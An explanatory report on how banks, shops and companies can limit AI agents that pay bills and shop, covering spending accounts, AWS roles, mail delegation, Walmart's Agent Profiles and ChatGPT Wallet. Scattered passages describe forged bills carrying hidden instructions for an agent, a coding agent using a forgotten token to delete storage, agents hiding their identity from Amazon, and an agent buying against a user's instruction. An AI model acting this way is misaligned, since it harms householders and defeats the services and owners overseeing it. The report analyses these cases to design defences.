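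With a US bastion account, the agent could pay the bill through bill-pay or automatic debit. *You have protections when it comes to automatic debit payments*, a page from the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, explains that in bill-pay the customer tells the bank to send money to the company, while in automatic debit the customer permits the company to take it. If the agent has the login for bill-pay and the bank lets it add a payee, the forged bill could cost the householder everything in the spending account plus any refills, though the main account would be safe.

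Automatic debit is safer here because the agent doesn't need to pay. The householder authorizes the real electricity company to pull money from the spending account and gives the agent no login. The agent reads each bill and warns the householder if the amount looks wrong. A planted instruction can't redirect the payment because the agent can't make payments.

The CFPB says the company should give at least ten days' notice if a payment will differ from the authorized amount or range, or from the most recent payment. This would usually give the householder time to object. But if a summer bill came to $220 and the account held $200, the payment might still fail, and the householder could owe a late fee.

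In the UK, the householder could agree to a VRP consent for the electricity company, capped at £200 per payment and per month and expiring after a year. If the payment company let an agent start payments under this consent, the forged bill could change only the amount. An agent that paid £200 against a true bill of £110 would send the extra £90 to the householder's own supplier, which could credit or refund it. If the householder took three weeks to notice, the overpayments could fall in two calendar months, so the agent could send at most £400.

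| | US bastion account with bill-pay | UK variable recurring payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive money | Anyone the agent can add as a payee | The electricity company |
| What limits the amount | The balance and refills | A maximum per payment and per period |
| What a forged bill could do | Send the balance to a fraudster | Cause an overpayment to the supplier |
| How to stop the agent | Stop refills and empty the account | Revoke the consent at the bank |
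| Use for groceries | Wherever the store takes the account or its card | Not in the first phase |

One practical weakness of the UK consent is that a cap close to the usual bill will be too low in a cold winter. The bank has to reject a £230 payment even if the bill is correct. The payment company should tell the householder, who could then pay that bill themselves. This inconvenience seems reasonable, since no email can change the limit.

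For groceries, a UK householder could combine the two designs today if their bank and payment company support sweeping. They would open a spending account for the agent and set up a VRP consent that allows transfers of up to £150 a week into it from the main account. This link pulls money from the main account, but the main bank enforces the weekly limit and would have to refuse if faulty software or a fraudster asked for a second £150 in the same week.

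## Roles, delegates and two-person approval in companies

A spending cap at the bank limits what an agent pays, but not which files it deletes, whose name goes on an email or who checks an invoice first. Companies have to control all of these, because every day their employees handle money, mail and records that aren't their own. They are now applying the methods they developed for staff to AI agents, and some of those methods would suit a household too.

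### Borrowing a role for a few hours

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and storage to companies. In its system, a role is a set of permissions that an approved person or program can borrow. The borrower "assumes" the role and receives temporary credentials for one session. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains that the borrower gives up its own permissions during that session. An engineer who could normally delete a database can't do so with the credentials of a role that only allows reading files.

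The request for a session can also include a session policy, which lists what this one session may do. The session gets only the permissions that appear in both lists:

session's permissions = role's policy ∩ session policy

AWS's example uses a bucket (a container for stored files) named "productionapp". The role can list, read, write and delete the files, but the session policy leaves out deletion. The last row below adds a hypothetical case that isn't in AWS's example, where the session policy also includes a permission the role lacks.

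| Action | In the role's policy | In the session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read files | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Write files | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Delete files | Yes | No | Refused |
| Create a new bucket | No | Yes | Refused |

A session policy can only remove permissions, whereas each extra OAuth scope adds access. If a grocer offered roles, the householder could set up a role that can search, fill a basket and place orders, then start a session without permission to order whenever they only wanted a price.

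The session policy is optional, so an agent that requests its own session could leave the policy out and receive everything the role allows. AWS describes a safer arrangement, in which one party obtains the narrowed credentials and passes them to the user who needs them. In a household, the grocer's app on the householder's phone could do this.

A company can also attach a rule to the bucket itself. In AWS's example, this rule denies deletion to everyone, and an explicit denial overrides any permission in a role. A rule like this on PocketOS's storage volume could have stopped the coding agent whichever token it found, unless the token also let it remove the rule.

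Role credentials last from one to 12 hours, according to kube-dojo's *Module 1.1*, a tutorial on AWS. If an agent takes 20 minutes to do the weekly shop and a thief copies its credentials as it finishes, the thief can use them for another 40 minutes in a one-hour session, or 11 hours and 40 minutes in a 12-hour one. Expiry is useful because nobody has to remember to revoke the credentials. It does little against a fast mistake such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

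### Whose name goes on an email

Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organizations, has two permissions for sending mail in someone else's name. Send As makes a delegate's message appear to come from the other person or group, while Send on Behalf shows both names in the From line, according to Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online*.

Microsoft's *Give Users Send As Permission*, an older guide, has examples of both Send As and Send on Behalf. A help-desk technician uses Send As so that replies come from the help desk, not the technician. Chris, who has Send on Behalf permission for Michelle's mailbox, sends a message that arrives from "Chris on behalf of Michelle". According to Microsoft, programs can read the same information from two fields in the message. The "sender" field identifies the user who sent it, and the "from" field identifies the person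 or group it is meant to come from.

Send As looks just like impersonation to the recipient, but the technician signs in with their own account, so the company's mail server can identify who is writing.

Send on Behalf would be the better model for the household's medical appointment. A receptionist who saw that an agent had written for the patient might phone before canceling an operation. The sender label would also help doctors, who can already mistake a carer's message for the patient's.

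If an administrator gives the same user both permissions, Exchange applies Send As, according to Microsoft's *Allow members to send as or send on behalf of a group*, and the delegate's name disappears. That is wrong for this purpose. A consumer mail provider should apply Send on Behalf instead, at least for agents, so that the label stays. The older guide describes a better arrangement for granting the permissions. Outlook users could set up Send on Behalf for their own mailbox, but Send As, which hides the delegate, was harder to give because it required commands in PowerShell, a tool for administrators.

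Neither permission limits what the delegate writes or to whom, the same gap as in Gmail's scope for sending.

### One person prepares, another releases

Many companies require two people for a payment. In a typical arrangement, it goes through four steps:

1. An employee enters the payee, the account number and the amount, and attaches the invoice.
2. The payment software holds the payment as pending.
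3. A second person signs in with their own login, checks the details and either releases or rejects the payment.
4. The bank sends the money only after the release. If anyone changes the amount or account number first, the payment needs a new approval.

The software has to stop the preparer from releasing their own payment. Otherwise one stolen login is enough to send money, whatever the company's rules require.

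PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) reports a survey in which 57% of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a callback for outgoing payments. In a callback, someone contacts the payee to confirm the details. The survey combined the two methods, so the share requiring two approvals may be much lower. In a separate study, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments. This saves time but, like Amazon's $20 threshold, may miss a large sum split into small payments.

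Two approvers help most when they make different mistakes. If each misses one bad payment in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If the second person releases whatever the first prepared, the company still misses one in five. Two people who read the same forged invoice will also see the same false account number. Calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had is more useful here, because the fraudster didn't provide that number.

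An AI agent could take the preparer's place. It would read the $140 electricity bill and enter the payment at the bank, and the householder would release it from a phone the agent can't use. This gives a person who lives alone two separate parties for each payment, though the protection depends on how carefully the householder reads the requests. Using a second AI agent as the approver would give less protection than it appears to, because the white text in a forged bill could fool both agents if they run on the same model.

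The bank would have to offer personal customers a login that can prepare payments but never release them.

### Within the limit but outside the authority

PYMNTS reports that financial-technology companies are building corporate cards for AI agents, with authority ranging from a single transaction to a recurring budget. These cards can enforce an exact spending limit, but an agent can stay under the limit and still buy something nobody authorized.

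PYMNTS describes a case in which a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and an agent then finds a cheaper quote from another seller. If the renewal costs $1,000, the card's limit is $1,200 and the new quote is $800, the purchase would go through and the agent might report a saving of $200. But the company approved only the original supplier, perhaps after checking its contract and security, so the new seller needs a new approval.

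The same thing could happen at home if a householder asks an agent to renew the home insurance for up to $900 and it buys a $700 policy without flood cover from another insurer. A card restricted to the original insurer would block this purchase, but it would allow a cheaper policy without flood cover from that insurer. A card payment normally shows the seller and the amount, not the terms of the policy. Only the insurer could check those terms, and it would need to know what the householder had asked for.

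PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company's agents need permission to spend rather than money of their own. The treasury would keep the cash in one place and set rules for each agent's identity, limits, payees and purpose. Virtual cards and bank transfers would just be ways to carry out an approved payment.

With a bastion account, by contrast, the agent gets a small sum and can't reach the rest. Central funds make sense for a company with hundreds of agents, because hundreds of separate balances would be a nuisance to manage. But they also make every rule more important, because if the rules fail, the agent may be able to draw on the whole treasury, whereas an agent with a $200 bastion account can lose only $200. A household with one or two agents gains little from central funds and is probably better off with a bastion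 account.

### Agents in the company directory

All these controls work better if the company can tell its agents from its staff. Companies keep a directory of their accounts and what each may use. Microsoft's directory product, Entra, has a feature called Agent ID that gives AI agents their own identities. Agent ID became generally available in April 2026, according to *Control 2.26*, a third-party guide, and requires a Microsoft Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 license.

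Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* distinguishes an agent's owners, who manage its technical configuration, from its sponsors, who answer for its purpose, decide how long it should exist and review its access. Microsoft separates the two roles so that a company can keep control of its agents without giving anyone excessive permissions. Administrators can also use the sponsor record to find out who is responsible for an agent, according to Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026).

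An agent may keep running after its sponsor changes jobs. Entra can notify managers when a sponsor leaves or changes roles, and can transfer the sponsorship automatically. Microsoft says this is meant to prevent orphaned agents. *Control 2.26* lists these tasks among the parts still in preview.

In Microsoft Entra, companies create agent identities from a blueprint, a parent definition that many agents can share. According to Microsoft, an administrator can use the blueprint's page to see every agent made from it, revoke its permissions and open its logs. Entra has separate templates for agents that act on behalf of a user and agents that act on their own. The distinction is useful because only agents that act for a user have a particular person whose permissions can serve as an upper limit.

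Ibrahim and Li want companies to reuse the permissions they already have. An employee's assistant could inherit the employee's access to documents, with a further limit such as "allow agent to edit proposals but not budgets". The system would check each action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it had received. This would save administrators from writing new rules for every agent. But if an employee has access to folders they no longer need, the agent will inherit that access unless someone narrows it.

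### NIST begins inside organizations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency whose security guidelines many companies follow. In February 2026 its cybersecurity center published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible project on agents. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments by April 2 on how to identify and authorize agents, record their actions and limit the damage from prompt injection.

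Several of their questions are hard even for a well-run company. They ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources into a result more sensitive than any one of them. For example, an assistant with access to a dozen managers' calendars might work out that layoffs are coming, although no single calendar entry is secret. They also ask how to tie an agent's action to a human approval so firmly that nobody can later deny it.

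The paper proposes using existing standards, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol. It also discusses SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across systems. A company could use SCIM to remove a retired agent from many services at once, though SCIM doesn't control what an agent may do.

Booth and colleagues started with agents inside organizations, where a company has more control over the agents and the systems they use. Their three suggested cases are security analysis, software development, and office work such as managing calendars. Their first stage excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, and they wrote that agents for individuals or the public could come later.

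It is reasonable to begin with agents inside a single company, since the company can register the agent, set its permissions and read all the logs. But a householder's shopping agent is an outside agent to the grocer, the bank and the clinic. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, points out that NIST deferred the case of consumer agents that cross company boundaries.

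NIST has since published more, without yet completing the project:

- In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on the comments to warn against sharing credentials with agents, giving them long-lived keys and granting overly broad access. It described consumer services as the harder case because a business has little control over the customer's agent and may mistake it for the customer.
- In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines to help organizations protect identity and access tokens from misuse.
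- In October, NIST published a second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).
- In November, one of the concept paper's authors was due to present the feedback at a conference. The announcement, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, gave the number of formal responses as more than 600 and described a project to demonstrate agent identity and authorization as planned.

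The web page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". NCCoE, which is part of NIST, has posted a summary of the comments there and takes feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet drafted a project description, so a household is unlikely to get a standard from this work soon.

Congress could push NIST to address consumers' use of agents by passing the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. According to Luitel, the bill covers agents that act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and would generally require them to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST to find or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent.

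### Companies grant too much as well

Companies do not always do all this well. In *Back to the Future*, NIST describes broad, role-based permissions as a continuing problem, which it attributes to old technology, poor implementation and "entitlements creep", the gradual build-up of permissions that nobody removes. Giving people access only when they need it is still not universal practice. The post gives no figures, but it draws on the public comments and on extensive contact with people who work on these systems.

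When Microsoft released a preview of Agent ID in 2025, it similarly reported that few organizations understood how many agents they had. It warned that the spread of agents could lead to excessive permissions and orphaned accounts. Microsoft had a product to sell, so its account isn't neutral, but it is consistent with the figure Otsuka and colleagues cite, which shows that few organizations give agents their own identities.

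Excess permissions are more dangerous with agents than with employees. A clerk may go years without noticing that they can delete a database, but an agent that runs into an obstacle may try every route it can find. NIST warns that an agent may use forgotten credentials to gain more power, much as the coding agent did at PocketOS.

Audit logs don't necessarily reveal a compromised agent. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, reported on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. In one scenario from the guidance, a compromised agent with too many permissions approves payments or changes contracts, but the audit log looks normal because each entry shows an agent doing something it had permission to do.

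### What a household lacks

Companies make these mistakes even though they employ people to prevent them. Households have no such staff, so a consumer service would have to build much of the protection into its default settings.

| What a company can have | What a household usually has | What a service could supply by default |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator who creates and removes agents | The account holder, when they have time | Ready-made roles that expire |
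| Written rules on who may buy what | A sentence typed to the agent | A short form with the store, the amount and the permitted items |
| Staff who read the logs | Receipts from several businesses | A weekly list of the agent's actions, under the agent's own name |
| A second approver | Perhaps a spouse | Release from the householder's phone, with a delay for new payees |

Ready-made roles would probably help most. Few householders will write a policy like AWS's, but many could choose between "compare prices", "fill my basket" and "order up to $150 a week". The grocer would write the permissions behind each choice and start with the narrowest. NIST's post concludes that in consumer services the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing passwords. Carers' use of patients' passwords suggests this is right.

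The roles should expire automatically. A grocer could end an agent's access after 90 days unless the householder renews it, and sooner if the agent hasn't placed an order for a month. This would partly replace a sponsor's access review. The renewal reminder should show which permissions the agent has used, so that a householder who allowed it to order but only ever asked for prices could remove the permission to order.

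A household's records are harder to put together than a company's. Luitel imagines a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The store has the order, the agent's maker has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel suggests that each company store the same short-lived reference number for the task. The stores and payment services would have to agree to do this, since no householder can arrange it.

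A household with no second approver can rely on a delay instead. If an agent adds a new payee, the bank could alert the householder and wait a day before allowing the first payment. Householders could also name someone they trust as a second approver for large payments, but the bank shouldn't require it, because some people live alone and others would be expected to name the relative most likely to misuse their money.

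A company administrator can see every agent in one directory, but no single service can give a householder the same view. The grocer, bank, mail provider and clinic would each have their own list, so a householder who stopped using an agent would have to remove it in four places. The agent's maker could offer one button that sends all four a request to revoke access. If the maker went out of business or the button failed, the accounts the householder had forgotten would still close on the expiry dates set at each service.

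## Walmart's Agent Profiles and the services that refuse agents

On October 21, 2026, Walmart announced a profile for each agent a customer uses, a gateway that connects agents to its systems, and terms that agents have to follow (*Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). A grocer that wanted to offer households ready-made roles for their agents would probably build something similar. Amazon and several large banks, by contrast, block agents that their customers send.

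Walmart planned to launch the profiles in November, a date that PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) repeated on October 29. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) described the gateway as an early, invitation-only program for agent makers. The public details therefore come mostly from Walmart's description of its design and don't yet show how well the profiles work for customers.

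### How an Agent Profile works

Walmart designed the profiles so that agents wouldn't have to impersonate customers. When an agent shops with a customer's login, its orders appear among the customer's own, so a household can't tell from the order history which items a person chose. Walmart also complained that agents can be slow, make errors and get stuck when they use its website, which it built for people.

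To set up a profile, the customer starts in the agent's app, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Meta's Muse, a consumer agent released in September. The first time the agent shops through the gateway, Walmart automatically creates a profile for it. The customer then signs in to Walmart to authorize the agent and link the profile to their account. The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol to search for products and place orders, which appear separately from the customer's.

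The customer can approve every purchase or let the agent buy within a spending limit. The first option is the default, according to *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026). The agent never receives the card number, so it can't use the card at another store or paste the number into another company's form. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* adds that customers can revoke an agent's access at any time and don't need a paid Walmart+ membership.

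Walmart also restricts what the agent learns about the customer. In Walmart's example, which Sunil quotes, a household has a favorite bread or milk, and Walmart points the agent to that product without sharing the wider shopping history. This is a better design than a login that exposes years of orders. However, an agent could still piece together much of the history by asking for the household's usual choice in every aisle. Walmart could reduce this risk by limiting such requests to items on the current shopping list.

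The terms also set rules for the agents. Sunil reports that agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", may not change the customer's payment method, and may use only the information a task requires. Walmart said it would block agents that break the rules.

Walmart compares creating a profile to adding a cardholder to a credit card, with a limit and a record of what that person spends. The profile is usefully narrower, because it works only with Walmart and its warehouse chain, Sam's Club, while an extra cardholder can normally spend at any shop that takes the card.

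### The weekly shop under a $150 limit

Suppose the householder links an agent and sets a limit of $150, meaning $150 of groceries a week. Rijo points out that Walmart didn't say in its announcement whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month, so it's unclear how much the agent could spend in a week.

| If the limit applies | What a $150 limit would allow |
|---|---|
| Per order | Ten orders in a week could cost $1,500 |
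| Per day | Up to $1,050 a week |
| Per week | $150 a week, as the householder intended |
| Per month | $150 for the whole month |

A limit per order would have the same weakness as Amazon's old $20 threshold, which didn't cap total spending. A monthly limit would let the agent spend the whole month's money on the first day. The customer also sets limits for each profile, so a household with two agents at $150 each could spend $300 unless Walmart adds a shared cap.

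As with a prepaid card, a spending limit alone would not stop the agent from sending gift cards to a stranger, and neither would the reported rule against changing the payment method. If the householder keeps the default setting, they can catch such an order on the approval screen, as long as the screen clearly shows the address and the items.

Walmart can enforce the spending limit and the approval step because the agent's orders pass through its gateway, so both are much stronger than an instruction typed to the agent. Walmart can't enforce the rule about the shopper's intentions, because it doesn't know what the householder told the agent. If the householder asks only for the price of a $90 coffee machine and the agent buys it, as with the unwanted shirt, Walmart receives an order within the limit from an agent with permission to buy.

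Luitel attributes this kind of mistake to standing authorization, in which a permission approved weeks ago still works even though today's instruction forbids the purchase. Luitel proposes that the agent's maker turn each request into limits that another company can check, such as "search for 15 minutes" and "no purchase". The user would approve these limits and the maker would sign them. The retailer would then verify them at checkout and refuse to sell the coffee machine, even though the agent had wider access to the account. Signed purchase mandates are one attempt to carry such limits between companies. Walmart could more simply offer a switch that lets an agent search but not buy.

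None of these controls applies if the agent avoids the gateway. An agent using the householder's browser may already be signed in to Walmart's website, with no spending limit. It might also be able to raise its own limit or approve its own order there, depending on what Walmart asks for when it tries. Walmart can try to detect agents on its website, but the commercial detector in the browser-agent experiment caught only one of seven agents. The householder would therefore need to keep the agent out of the ordinary Walmart session, and Walmart should require a fresh identity check before anyone changes an agent's limit.

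The householder can revoke one agent's access by deleting its profile, without affecting the rest of the account. But if the agent had just placed an order, the householder would still have to cancel it in time.

In a dispute, the separate order list would show that the agent placed the order, but the agent's maker would still hold the record of the instruction not to buy.

Walmart's reported rules impose duties on the agent and allow Walmart to block it, but they leave unclear whether a customer can get a refund after a mistake, such as an agent ordering 40 tins of cat food. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reported that Walmart had already updated its general terms of use to cover mistakes as it introduced AI shopping tools. Target went further in terms it updated on March 22, under which purchases by an authorized agent are "considered transactions authorized by you", according to TechSpot.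 A Target spokesperson said customers could still try to return the goods. If Walmart had a similar clause, the agent's separate order history would be much less useful to the customer, because proving that the agent chose the cat food would not get the money back.

### Amazon's block and the Perplexity case

Amazon restricts outside agents in policy and in practice. According to EMARKETER, a market-research company, Amazon updated its policies to prohibit agents from copying human behavior or evading captchas, the puzzles websites use to stop automated visitors. Amazon also reserved the right to bar or limit agents at its discretion, so following the rules doesn't guarantee an agent access.

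In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse. Amazon said that it had unsuccessfully asked Meta to exclude it from the service, that Meta had no permission to use its site, and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that customers saw a notice saying unauthorized AI agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. The block may have affected many people, since the research company Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had more than ten million downloads. Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI.

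Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, whose agent can shop in a customer's account. Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly making purchases on its marketplace and trying to "conceal" its agents so that they could keep using the site without authorization. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from accessing Amazon's website through Comet. Such an order protects one side while the case continues but does not settle it.

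The case is difficult because the customer and Amazon both have an interest in the account. The customer lets Comet sign in and buy something, but Amazon runs the site and has told Perplexity to stay out. If the customer's permission is enough, Amazon has to serve any software a customer chooses, including software it considers unsafe. Requiring Amazon's permission as well would mean that customers can use an agent only where the shop agrees, even for purchases they could easily make themselves.

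The alleged concealment is a separate issue from the customer's consent. Someone could believe customers should be free to send agents and still think the agents should identify themselves. A shop can't offer an agent a smaller set of permissions if the agent poses as a person.

Amazon refuses other companies' shopping agents but promotes its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, and a feature called Buy for Me. CBS News' *Walmart partners with OpenAI so shoppers can buy things directly in ChatGPT* explains that when customers want something Amazon doesn't stock, they can tap a button to have Amazon buy it from the brand's own website. The two positions are consistent if the other shops have agreed to Amazon's purchases, but customers may reasonably wonder why Amazon's agent can buy from other shops when other companies' agents can't buy from Amazon.

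### Banks that let agents read but not pay

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reported that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab let outside agents read account information but block them from transferring customers' funds. The article, published on a small AI news site, doesn't quote a written policy from any of the four companies, so their exact rules may differ.

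Cross also reported that Schwab blocks a "double-digit" number of unauthorized agent logins each week, citing its chief executive, Rick Wurster. Taken literally, that is fewer than 100 a week at a company with millions of customers. Perhaps very few customers have tried to log in with an agent, or perhaps Schwab catches only the agents that are easiest to recognize, in which case the number is a poor guide to how many get through.

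It makes sense to treat reading and paying differently, because a bank may be unable to recover a transfer once a fraudster has moved the money on, whereas the householder can return a coffee machine. Reading still carries a risk, since a bank statement can reveal a person's salary, debts and doctors.

Read-only access would suit the automatic-debit arrangement for the household's electricity bill, because the agent could also check that each payment matched the emailed bill. For the agent to start the payment itself, the householder would need a bastion account at a bank that allows it.

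The agent could also have its own payment card. According to Cross, the payment processor FIS argued in October for virtual cards with spending limits, a list of permitted merchants and automatic expiry. A bank could issue such a card without letting the agent sign in to the main account. The card would suit the grocery order better than the electricity bill if the electricity company charges extra for cards or doesn't accept them.

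The services have now taken quite different positions on the same agents.

| Service | Position on outside agents | What the householder's agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Admits agents through its gateway, under its terms | Order with approval or within a limit, once the profile is available |
| Home Depot | Will admit agents that identify themselves and their customer | Shop, if its maker and Home Depot agree on how it identifies itself |
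| Amazon | Blocks agents it has not authorized | Nothing in the account, unless Amazon authorizes it |
| Four large financial companies | Allow reading but block transfers | Check a balance or a payment |

PYMNTS attributes Home Depot's position to its chief information officer, Angie Brown. The company was still discussing with Meta how Muse should identify itself. Asking for the customer's identity as well as the agent's makes sense, because a shop that knows only that the agent is Muse can't tell whose order it is handling or whose limit to apply.

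### When refusing an agent is reasonable

A service has good reasons to refuse an agent that signs in as a customer with that customer's password. Thieves also use software to try stolen passwords, so banks and shops look for logins that don't match the account holder's usual behavior. If they ignored these mismatches whenever the visitor might be a customer's agent, they would make theft easier. Even an agent that is working for the customer may be acting on text planted by a fraudster.

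When an agent makes mistakes, the shop may also have to process returns and answer complaints about software it neither built nor chose. Cross writes that merchants currently bear the cost of disputed agent purchases by default, under card rules designed for human buyers. Amazon could also argue that customers will blame it for a late or mistaken order even when the agent caused the problem. Walmart's remarks about agents getting stuck on its website support this concern, although Walmart responded by building them a different way in.

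Walmart's design weakens the case for shops banning agents completely. When an agent has its own profile, the shop can recognize it as an agent, and the agent can't see the card number or exceed a limit that the shop enforces. It could still order the wrong groceries, but the damage would be smaller than with a shared password. A shop that refused even this kind of agent would need to explain why a customer may send a teenager with a debit card, or a neighbor with a list, but not software with a tighter limit than either.

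Customers also have a practical reason to choose which agent shops for them. An agent that can check several stores may find that one charges $9 for coffee and another $7. A store's own assistant has little reason to recommend cheaper coffee elsewhere. People who have trouble using websites, perhaps because of poor eyesight, may benefit most because they need the help.

Amazon's commercial interests give some reason to doubt that safety is its only concern. EMARKETER interpreted Amazon's restrictions as a way to protect its advertising business, which accounted for more than 10% of net revenue. A person searching for coffee sees sponsored products, but an agent can go straight to the item it was asked to find, so advertisers have less reason to pay. Amazon's security concerns may still be genuine, but its request that Meta leave Amazon out of Muse suggests that a visible label on the agent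 would not have satisfied it.

A shop's own assistant isn't neutral, and an outside agent may not be either, because its maker has its own interests. In a PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. If one store pays more than another, an agent might favor it without telling the customer.

A ban can also make the original problem worse, because customers who want an agent badly enough may give it their password and use software that looks more human. The shop then has neither a spending limit nor a separate record of the agent's actions. The carers who used patients' passwords even though proxy accounts were available show how readily people do this when the approved route seems inconvenient. If a shop offers no approved route, its customers must either let an agent impersonate them or do the job themselves.

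On balance, banks have a better case than shops for refusing to let agents spend freely, because a mistaken transfer can be larger and harder to reverse than a grocery order. That risk is a better reason to limit agents' payments than to ban them permanently. Until banks offer something like a login that lets agents prepare payments but not release them, it is reasonable for banks to block transfers by agents they can't identify.

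Walmart also restricts customers' choice of agent, because it decides which agents can join its gateway. Its invitation-only beta is unlikely to include every small developer. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer might be unable to connect it even if it follows all the rules. Gateways would be fairer if companies published their entry requirements and explained each refusal, so that they couldn't reject a rival simply by calling it unsafe.

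Smaller stores may take longer to offer anything similar. In another PYMNTS survey, only 15% of merchants had product data ready for agents to read. A neighborhood grocer without this data would probably need the company that supplies its online store to build profiles and limits. Otherwise, households' agents may be able to shop safely only at a few very large retailers.

### What US law would require

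Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, could make it easier for services to recognize legitimate agents. According to Luitel, the bill covers agents that are transparent, documented, limited and revocable, and calls them "custodial user agents." An agent with a Walmart profile could fit this description fairly well if its maker also kept the records the bill calls for, but an agent that used a borrowed password and posed as a person would not.

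The bill asks NIST to find or develop a common standard for identifying a customer's agent. With that standard, a shop wouldn't need a separate agreement with every agent's maker. Home Depot and Meta, for example, could use it instead of inventing their own method. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require records linking the user's original request to the final purchase across all the companies involved, so a dispute over the coffee machine could still be hard to settle.

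A service that verifies an agent does not have to accept it. Amazon could confirm that a customer had authorized Muse to spend $50 and still decline the order. To protect the customer's choice, a law would have to require services to accept qualifying agents, or allow them to refuse only for stated reasons such as a failed identity check or evidence of fraud. The law would also need to let services set lower limits for risky actions, so that a bank would not have to allow a $40,000 transfer just because an agent had a valid credential.

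If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, Warner would have to introduce it again.

Banking law already addresses the narrower question of whether people can get their own financial data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give consumers information about their accounts on request, and the Act's definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for an individual. Congress wrote this before people used AI agents for banking, so it doesn't settle whether software counts as such a representative.

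The CFPB issued a detailed rule under this section in October 2024. It would have required banks to share data with companies a customer authorized, through a dedicated connection instead of the customer's password. The customer would have had to renew the authorization each year, and the company could have collected only what it reasonably needed for the service the customer requested. Banks challenged the rule in court. In August 2025, the CFPB reopened basic questions about it, including who can act as a consumer's representative and whether banks can charge for access. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finished reconsidering it.

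Even in its original form, the rule required banks to provide access to information but not to carry out an agent's transfers. A bank could have let the householder's agent see every past payment to the electricity company, refused to let it pay the next bill, and still complied.

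## ChatGPT Wallet and signed purchase mandates

Most shops have nothing like Walmart's Agent Profiles, so an agent needs another way to pay them within limits. Two recent designs attach the limits to the payment rather than to a shop account. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet gives an agent a substitute card number after the user approves a purchase. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user approves a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy or pay, and the shop and the payment companies check the purchase against it.

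### One purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched Wallet on November 13, 2026, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is available first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who use it through OpenAI's personal agents, known as dots (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Users must be at least 18 and have an eligible US-issued card (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026).

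Suppose a householder asks a dot to order $142 of groceries:

1. The householder adds a card to Wallet. They do this only once.
2. The dot fills a basket on the grocer's website.
3. The householder reviews the items, the total and the card.
4. They approve the order by passing a security check, for example with their face or a fingerprint. This creates a record of what they allowed the dot to buy.
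5. The payment network issues a payment token, which has its own card number, security code and expiry date.
6. The dot pays the grocer with the token. Neither of them sees the real card number.

The network issues the token only after the approval, so a dot that didn't request approval couldn't pay. Nothing like this stopped Operator from buying the $31 eggs, because the grocery account already had a saved card. Every purchase also needs its own check, whereas entering a password once allowed children to make in-app purchases for 15 minutes. An agent that controls a laptop might press "approve" by itself, but it can't supply a fingerprint.

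Constantin's list of what the user reviews doesn't include the delivery address. If the screen also leaves it out, a householder could approve the right food and have it sent to the wrong house.

The grocer still controls prices, delivery, returns and customer service, and can take the payment through its existing system. But it has to let the dot reach the checkout. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) warns that merchants' fraud filters may still block these purchases. OpenAI has published a guide for businesses on letting its agents through their firewalls, and is working with fraud-detection firms such as Forter and Riskified.

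This won't help at shops that deliberately refuse agents. In the week of the launch, United Airlines announced that it would restrict agents' access to its digital platforms, including access through travel agencies (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

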